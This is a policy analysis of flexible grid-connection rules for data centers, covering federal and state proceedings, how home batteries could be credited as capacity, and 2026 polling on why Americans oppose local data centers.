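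Most data centers would need batteries or generators to reach 50%. The four-hour minimum looks too short because the longest events are the most likely to force a utility to build. Walsh and colleagues expect four hours to cover nearly all peaks and equipment failures, but they suggest that states could require longer cuts during severe emergencies.

The new class would matter in four areas of state policy:

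- **Connection.** Utilities would study flexible requests first and include the promised cuts in the study.
- **Rates.** Flexible customers would pay the same share of the existing grid as other large customers, but not for upgrades they avoid. They could also post less collateral, since the utility would have less money at risk if they left.
- **Planning.** Load forecasts would include the promised cuts, so that a utility doesn't build a plant for demand that won't be there at the peak.
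- **Bring your own capacity.** A state that requires large customers to supply capacity would exempt flexible ones or count their cuts toward the requirement.

Only a long-term commitment would get a customer an earlier study or lower grid charges. A temporary commitment could still shorten the wait and reduce the capacity a customer has to bring while supply is short.

Walsh and colleagues argue that moving flexible projects ahead of older requests isn't unfair to developers who applied first, because flexible loads put less cost and risk on other customers. That is a good reason to favor permanent commitments to flexibility, provided the utility can enforce them.

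Six of the brief's seven authors work at Roselle, a law firm that has represented the energy developer Eolian before federal regulators, as the brief discloses. Eolian builds large batteries and could profit from these rules. The seventh, Tim Profeta, also worked on the original Duke study. As of March 2026, the authors knew of no state or utility with a working system that made full use of flexibility commitments.

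### The federal proceeding

Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states regulate local wires and retail sales. States have traditionally overseen connections for large customers, but many of the biggest data centers now connect directly to transmission lines. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC take charge of those connections for new loads above 20 MW.

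FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with separate orders telling the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules for large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. FERC listed five subjects to address, including new transmission services for flexible loads and ways to stop costs from shifting to other customers. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders didn't change any rules themselves. But FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

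The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes a different plan from each of five operators. Some focus on flexibility and others on bring-your-own-capacity rules or cost transparency, so a data center company working in several regions may need a different contract in each. Two weeks later, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) reported that developers faced a more fractured landscape than ever.

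### PJM

In January 2026 PJM's board decided that large loads should bring their own capacity or accept curtailment when supply runs short. PJM's market monitor wanted a stricter rule requiring new loads to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the monitor's complaint, RTO Insider reported.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan as well, including its "bring your own new capacity" rules and an interim service for large loads. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, gives two reasons: curtailing loads that lack matching new generation would intrude on state authority and might be discriminatory. PJM's board had recognized part of the legal problem in January, writing that PJM "does not have authority to direct individual retail loads to curtail demand".

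Walsh and colleagues had already proposed a way around that limit. A state can require, in a data center's connection agreement, that it cut its power use when PJM issues an instruction. PJM would then announce the shortage, and the local utility would enforce the cut under state law. Many of PJM's 13 states would have to cooperate, and one state acting alone can't fully protect its residents from the capacity price, because data centers elsewhere in the region raise it too.

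PJM has proposed studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A one-year study would be a big improvement, but data centers would still have to wait for any construction the study found necessary.

PJM's rules are further along for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three new services for them, including an interim one for customers who accept interruptions until the utility finishes its upgrades. In June 2026 FERC accepted some of PJM's proposed terms and rejected others, according to the National Law Review.

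### Texas

Texas's curtailment law, Senate Bill 6, was enacted in June 2025 and covers new loads of 75 MW or more. In an emergency, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, can have them cut their demand or switch to backup generators so that fewer homes lose power.

The law makes blackouts less likely for households but probably won't reduce construction much. Planners build enough to keep emergencies rare, so a cut in demand that is available only in an emergency doesn't let them build less. Walsh and colleagues argue that flexible loads have to be available earlier, when the grid is strained but still working normally.

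ERCOT has been developing an arrangement closer to that. A data center could connect before the grid upgrades are finished if it registered as a "controllable load resource". ERCOT can turn down such a resource much as it turns down a power plant. In early 2026, ERCOT aimed to present a new process for studying large loads to its board in June. Texas can change such rules more easily than PJM's states, because one state commission oversees both the local utilities and the transmission grid within ERCOT.

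In September that commission adopted weaker connection rules than it had proposed in March. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet startup deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Both changes make it easier to hold a place in line for a project that may never be built. ERCOT's queue had already reached about 226 GW of large loads in November 2025, more than twice the Texas grid's record peak demand. None of these rules will speed up a connection while Governor Abbott's halt on approvals lasts.

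### Where flexible loads already get something

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, makes the clearest offer. Its new service lets large loads connect quickly if they agree that the operator may cut their service when the grid is strained. FERC approved it in June 2026 (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). The operator had previously turned away many requests because the customers couldn't show that they had enough power supply.

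California's utility commission adopted a similar offer for local wires in February 2026. Where a local circuit is short of capacity, a new customer can start early if it keeps its demand under a set limit during certain hours while the utility upgrades the circuit. The offer ends when the upgrade is finished, and accepting it doesn't move the customer up the queue for full service.

Other new rules are mostly about who pays. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes the spread of large-load tariffs, standard terms that make it more expensive to request power and then not use it. In July, New Jersey lawmakers sent the governor a bill requiring a tariff for data centers of at least 50 MW (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). Such tariffs protect other customers if a project fails, but high minimum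 charges and collateral can discourage a flexible project that puts less money at risk.

The US House passed a bill in September to limit the costs that data centers shift to other customers. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The new Congress will have to start again unless the Senate also passes the bill before 3 January.

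### How a regulator would count home batteries

Sunrun's offer to hyperscalers works only if regulators accept flexibility from outside the data center site. Elizabeth Whitney, whose firm represents not-for-profit utilities, has urged FERC to accept it. But a regulator would have to decide how much data center load a given group of batteries offsets.

The number of home batteries needed to offset a data center depends on how the rule counts their output. If each Powerwall counts at its rated output of 11.5 kW, about 8,700 would offset a 100 MW data center. If the rule requires four hours of steady output and each household keeps a fifth of its 13 kWh, each battery counts for 2.6 kW, and the data center needs about 38,500. If one in ten batteries doesn't respond, the number rises to nearly 43,000.

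A rule that treats the batteries as a power plant might also require a reserve of perhaps 15%, or batteries in about 6,400 more homes. The reserve wouldn't be needed if the rule treated them as a reduction in load, because the peak the operator plans for would be no higher than before.

The regulator must also decide whether the capacity is new. If a battery leaves a utility's program to join a hyperscaler's, the grid gains nothing. A battery that nobody was using at the peak could reasonably count as new even if it is years old. This matters for the 16 GW that Sunrun and its partners have offered, since nearly all of that equipment is already installed in homes.

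Walsh and colleagues doubt that a developer could find enough home batteries near a single data center to relieve its local power lines. They consider the batteries more promising where the grid is short of power plants instead. A utility could therefore count home batteries toward the capacity a data center has to provide and still make the data center wait for a new line.

If the batteries fall short, a contract could require the data center to cut its own load by the missing amount, which would give its owner a strong reason to buy more batteries than the minimum. After FERC's October decision, PJM has no approved region-wide rule for "bring your own capacity", so early deals such as Google's with Voltus depend on the terms of individual contracts and programs.

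### What still blocks agreement

Hyperscalers and utilities both say they want a deal. Norris told E&E News that trading demand cuts for a faster connection is "the holy grail for hyperscalers". In comments to FERC, Microsoft supported rules for voluntary curtailment and said those rules should give flexible loads a faster connection. Construction Dive reports that utilities agree flexibility can speed up connections and lower rates.

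Utilities and data center companies disagree about the details of flexibility or haven't worked them out. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) found that they were still looking for common operating guidelines. A company can't price a promise to cut its power use until it knows how much notice it will get, how long each cut may last and how many hours of cuts to expect each year. The dispute over a cap on those hours is part of the same problem.

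EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* asks both industries to adopt a shared framework that regions could adapt. That would let a company use one data center design in many places. But utilities and their regulators would still decide whether utility studies account for a data center's promised flexibility.

People interviewed by Martucci also said that utilities' profit model, which rewards construction, complicates new rules for large loads, as do the public backlash and shifting state policies.

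### Faster access in exchange for better terms

Pomerantz, of the Energy and Policy Institute, argued in September that governments can trade faster connections for terms that lower everyone's rates, because data center companies care most about speed. He thinks large-load tariffs are better than private deals but don't guarantee that data centers cover their costs. Alabama Power, for example, redacted the key terms of the data center contracts it filed. It also proposed that future contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators object.

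Pomerantz expects more companies to leave the grid if connections stay slow. Microsoft and Chevron are developing a gas-powered project of about 2 GW in West Texas, some 30 miles from Amazon's 7.6 GW one. He says Amazon's project could become the country's largest single source of carbon emissions, which is plausible. If it ran constantly and emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, as an efficient gas plant typically does, it would emit about 27 million tonnes a year, compared with around 20 million for the largest US coal plants.

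The off-grid gas projects that BloombergNEF tracks would raise emissions from US power generation by 20 to 33% if developers built them all. Pomerantz acknowledges that many won't go ahead. Those that do may pollute more than a normal gas plant, because efficient turbines are scarce and some developers plan to run less efficient engines around the clock. A 2025 Utah law makes it easier for large customers to leave their utility. They can choose a private supplier if the utility can't serve them in time, but the utility then no longer has to serve them.

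Pomerantz predicts that investor-owned utilities will fight such a deal at least as hard as data center developers will. California's experience only partly supports this. PG&E and Southern California Edison, both investor-owned, developed flexible connections before the state required a standard offer. But those connections are temporary, so the utilities still build the upgrades and earn a return on them. Permanent commitments would test his prediction better because they would eliminate some of that construction.

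Utilities say their contracts already protect other customers, and they blame the delays on the number and size of the requests. Dominion told Virginia regulators in February that it had managed without a formal queue until recent growth made one necessary. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, a separate nonprofit, told FERC that the grid upgrades needed for the new loads were "unprecedented". Its members own it and it has no outside shareholders, so its account is good evidence that the delays aren't only about profit. The claim that contracts protect other customers is harder to accept while utilities keep the main terms secret, and regulators could test it by making those terms public.

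## Does the proposal answer what opponents object to?

Grid flexibility could address complaints about electricity bills and reduce the number of new power plants and lines. It does almost nothing about water, noise, land, secrecy, tax breaks or distrust of AI, and most opponents have several of these complaints at once. Its main benefit for developers is a faster grid connection, which many local campaigners would see as a drawback.

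### Reactions to the argument

Powell and Al-Shakarchi's session in Detroit seems to have drawn almost no public reply. The closest thing to a follow-up is Sunrun's sponsored interview on Latitude Media.

The energy trade press has been more receptive to the general idea of grid flexibility than voters have been to data centers. Lacey (2026) presented grid utilization and home batteries as part of a "new playbook" for utilities and Big Tech in the September podcast *Utilities and Big Tech lost trust. How can they earn it back?*

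Sarah Hunt, who runs the right-leaning Rainey Center, makes the political case more directly than either executive. In Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*, she says people don't oppose data centers themselves and are only "opposed to paying for them on their power bill". If she is right, a believable promise of lower bills would end most of the opposition. Her center's polling found that voters became more supportive of AI data centers when they heard about policies such as President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary pact in which technology companies agree to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. This is evidence that bills matter to voters, but it doesn't show that bills are their only concern.

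### Why people oppose data centers

Opposition to local data centers grew quickly. In August 2025, 43% of Americans would have supported a data center near them and 42% would have opposed one, according to a Heatmap poll cited by Pluribus News. By May 2026, seven in ten were opposed in Heatmap's survey of 4,118 registered voters. In August, 75% of 2,045 voters were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Another Heatmap poll, published in late October and cited by Gioino, found that more than 70% would oppose a data center planned for their area, with rising electricity prices the top reason.

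The timing supports Hunt. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share of people who blamed new data centers "a lot" for higher electricity prices rose from 28% to more than half. But people who dislike data centers for other reasons may be quicker to blame them for a high bill. In the May survey, 67% of adults under 35 blamed them a lot, compared with 44% of those over 65, although older people are probably more likely to pay a household's bill.

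Opponents who answer in their own words give a wider range of reasons. In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% against building data centers for AI locally, compared with 53% against a nuclear plant. The next month, Gallup asked members of its panel to explain their views. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, which includes higher utility bills but also the general cost of living and the use of taxpayers' money. So fewer than four in ten opponents specifically named energy use or economic harm, even if nobody named both.

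The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August 2026. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives the share who called data centers "mostly bad" for each of these:

| Topic | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
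| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Concern about energy costs grew, but concern about the environment and quality of life grew more.

Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a statistical attempt to separate these reasons. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center nearby would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected higher prices. Accounting for the other four beliefs cut that gap by about half. Expected effects on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

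That result is weaker evidence against Hunt than it looks. "Quality of life" is so broad that asking about it is close to asking whether people want the project at all, so it was bound to predict their answer well. The survey also predates most of the rise in blame over bills. Still, the result suggests that many people who complain about their bills have other objections too. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), at the University of Virginia, found the same in a June survey of more than 3,200 adults. Nearly 80% said that all five factors on its list had influenced their view, and the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

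### How much of it is about AI?

Some pollsters think data centers have become a stand-in for AI and the companies behind it. Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The firm attributed the opposition mainly to "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness", as quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Fortune (2026) highlighted the firm's finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data center. But that figure can't show whether living nearby affects people's views unless we also know how many supporters live near one. If about 8% of supporters do too, living nearby makes no difference, but if only 3% do, it makes a large difference.

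Survey questions that specify what data centers would be used for are more informative. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a technology think tank that favors the buildout, reports an August survey of 2,007 adults by the polling firm Public First. Support for building more data centers in the country exceeded opposition by 18 points when they were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but trailed it by 2 points when they were for training AI models. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The researchers concluded that people judged the other three on their own merits, but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry.

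Other evidence goes against this view. In April, Change Research (2026) tested descriptions of data centers with and without a mention of AI, and national support was 35% with it and 37% without. Leaving out AI may have made little difference because people already think of it when they hear "data center", whereas Public First's question gave them a different use to think about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points after March while people's expectations of AI hardly changed. Distrust of AI may therefore explain why so many people are opposed, but it is a poor explanation for why opposition grew so fast, and electricity bills explain that better.

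The wording also affects the total. In Public First's survey, only 46% opposed a local data center, partly because 28% neither supported nor opposed it. In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* came out on 23 November, nearly three weeks after the election. Its lower number comes from a different pollster, so it doesn't show that opposition has fallen since the summer.

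### Which objections could flexibility meet?

Two other complaints are about how governments and companies make deals. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, reports that 77% of 2,202 registered voters surveyed by Morning Consult in July were concerned that data center agreements "are negotiated without public input, sidelining voters who deserve a say". The question's wording is leading, so the true level of concern may be lower. VanderHart (2026) reported for Oregon's public broadcaster in August that nearly 75% of the state's voters opposed tax breaks for data centers.

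The percentages in this table come from different questions, so they can't rank the objections.

| Objection | How common it is | What flexibility could do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | 50% of adults call data centers mostly bad for energy costs | Limit the increase, if customers get the savings |
| New power plants and lines | 33% of adults would oppose them locally | Reduce how many utilities build |
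| Water use | 18% of opponents name it | Almost nothing |
| Noise and other pollution | 16% of opponents name it | Little, and generators could add to it |
| Land, traffic and quality of life | About 20% of opponents name it | Nothing at a large site |
| Deals made without the public | 77% of voters are concerned | Nothing |
| Tax breaks | Nearly 75% of Oregon voters oppose them | Nothing |
| Distrust of AI | Most of the remaining opponents in Gallup's survey | Nothing |

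Avoiding new plants and lines would reduce opposition only somewhat, because people dislike them less than they dislike data centers. In the Public First survey, 35% would support a power plant or other electric infrastructure in their community and 33% would oppose it. A column in the Washington Examiner quotes Heatmap's finding that Americans object more to data centers than to gas plants, wind farms, battery storage or nuclear plants.

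Complaints about energy use are also harder to answer than complaints about price. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) found in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* that electricity use was the biggest concern in May. A data center that gives up 0.5% of its electricity over a year still uses the other 99.5%. Someone who thinks AI wastes power won't be satisfied to hear that it uses the power when demand is low.

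Flexibility can make some local problems worse. If a data center cuts its grid demand by starting diesel or gas generators, the neighbors get more noise and exhaust, probably on the hottest days. Large on-site batteries avoid the exhaust, but some people fear they will catch fire. Home batteries elsewhere on the grid cause neither problem, which is an advantage of Powell's approach over on-site generators.

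Both companies also sell solar power, which may help them for reasons unrelated to flexibility. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a polling memo for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, found voters more receptive to local data centers that run on clean energy. An independent poll would be more convincing. The data centers would also need new clean supply, since using the existing grid more fully means burning more gas and coal in the short run.

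Sunrun's pilot of computing hardware in homes is the only part of the two companies' plans that addresses land use. It needs no large building, but the pilot is still tiny.

### What the industry offered after the vote

OpenAI made the most prominent offer two days after the election, when it published a National Community Compact and a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint (Slashdot, *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities*, 2026). The company pledged to cover its own power bills and post financial guarantees (Gioino, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, 2026). It also promised to listen to communities and to prevent its sites from straining local resources (Combs, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*, 2026).

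OpenAI had already committed in January to "paying our own way on energy", in a blog post quoted by Bisnow, a week after Microsoft made a similar pledge. OpenAI said its partners would pay for all the energy infrastructure required at its planned campus in Wisconsin. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details of both companies' plans weren't clear.

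The financial guarantees could be more useful than another promise to pay, because they can protect other customers if a project fails. How well a guarantee protects them depends on the amount, how long it lasts and whether a regulator can enforce it.

Even if OpenAI pays every bill it receives, its demand can push up PJM's capacity price. Flexibility could limit that effect, so the companies could reasonably offer both to pay their bills and to be flexible.

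OpenAI also wants to call its data centers "compute campuses". Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, reported this on 2 November, the day before the election, so the new name wasn't a reaction to the results. The brand strategist Allen Adamson told Fortune, "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse" (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). The new name seems unlikely to persuade anyone who will live next to a data center.

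Nvidia is instead turning to retrofitting small existing facilities, according to *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026). This responds to complaints about land better than grid flexibility does. Small sites could also stay below the 25-megawatt limits that several Ohio towns have just adopted.

The industry has also offered cash, Curi reported after the vote. In October, President Trump had urged companies to pay residents a "dividend", an idea promoted by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and modeled on Alaska's oil payments. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer of a project linked to Amazon proposed paying each resident $10,000, and residents compared the offer to a bribe.

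Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that most of the 2,500 registered voters surveyed in October would refuse a one-time payment of any size to accept a data center near them. The median among those willing to take money was around $10,000. In the Virginia survey, the median was $10,000 among everyone who didn't already support a local data center, though 22% of that group wanted more than $1 million. The results differ partly because Heatmap asked about a cash payment, while the Virginia researchers described a tax rebate for all residents, which sounds less like a bribe.

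People don't always do what they tell pollsters, especially about money, but these sums are far larger than anything flexibility could save a household. The Brattle study's national estimate comes to about $28 a year for a typical home, which would take more than 350 years to add up to $10,000. The saving may persuade people whose main complaint is unfair rates, but it is too small to compensate someone for living beside a data center they don't want.

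### Campaigners, consumer advocates and unions

Heatmap reports that state leaders have mostly preferred new electricity rules to moratoria, while many grassroots campaigners want a moratorium. Flexibility fits into new electricity rules but may work against the campaign for a moratorium. Campaigners often use delay to organize, negotiate or stop a project, and a five-year wait for a grid connection gives them time to do so. Offering flexible data centers a connection in two years takes away most of that time.

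Their view has wide support. Two thirds of Oregon voters want a temporary block on new AI data centers. If a piece of land had no other viable use, 49% of adults in the Public First survey would rather leave it empty, while 33% would build a data center on it. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings opposed new projects, mostly over water and power. People who speak at such meetings are usually more strongly opposed than their neighbors, but they are the ones local officials hear from.

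Consumer advocates are easier for the industry to satisfy, provided it accepts binding terms. In the October Consumer Reports survey, 84% of people supported a separate rate category for large users, which regulators could enforce. Oregon and Vermont have already passed rules to protect ratepayers. Travis Kavulla, head of policy at the home battery company Base Power, wants to replace the first-come, first-served queue with an "open season", in which new customers would pay for the grid expansion they cause. A flexible data center that caused less expansion should then pay less. Kavulla's company could benefit from such rules, but developers would find them harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge.

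Construction unions have a more mixed interest in flexibility. They want to build data centers, and faster connections would bring that work sooner. But their members also build power plants and transmission lines, and would have fewer jobs if the grid needed fewer of these. Installing home batteries also creates work, but it is spread over many small jobs that unions may find harder to organize. A union could reasonably support flexible data centers and still want the utility to build a new power plant.

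### Are data centers inevitable?

No particular data center site is inevitable, although Al-Shakarchi said in Detroit that data centers are "clearly inevitable in many ways". Voters rejected them in nearly every local contest in November. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center of up to 1.4 GW, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it, according to *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026). Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth about $68 billion, that local opposition disrupted in the second quarter of 2026.

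His argument is stronger for the country as a whole. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August, less than 2% of the nearly 39,000 US counties, cities, towns and townships. A developer turned away by one can often move to another. Oracle's co-CEO, Clay Magouyrk, told investors in September that "all of our eggs are not in a single basket". Baron Fung, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro Group, expects building to continue, with some delays and moves and with companies paying more of the cost. A disrupted project may also go ahead later, so the $68 billion isn't all lost.

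State limits would be much harder to avoid than local ones, and the new governors could soon test that in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. No state had enacted such a limit by May. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on very large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a closed paper mill in Jay, which the town had already approved. Her main objection was the missing exemption, so another governor might well sign a similar bill.

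"Inevitable" is also a poor word for persuading opponents. Many of them already believe that companies and officials make these deals without them, and the word implies that their vote won't matter.
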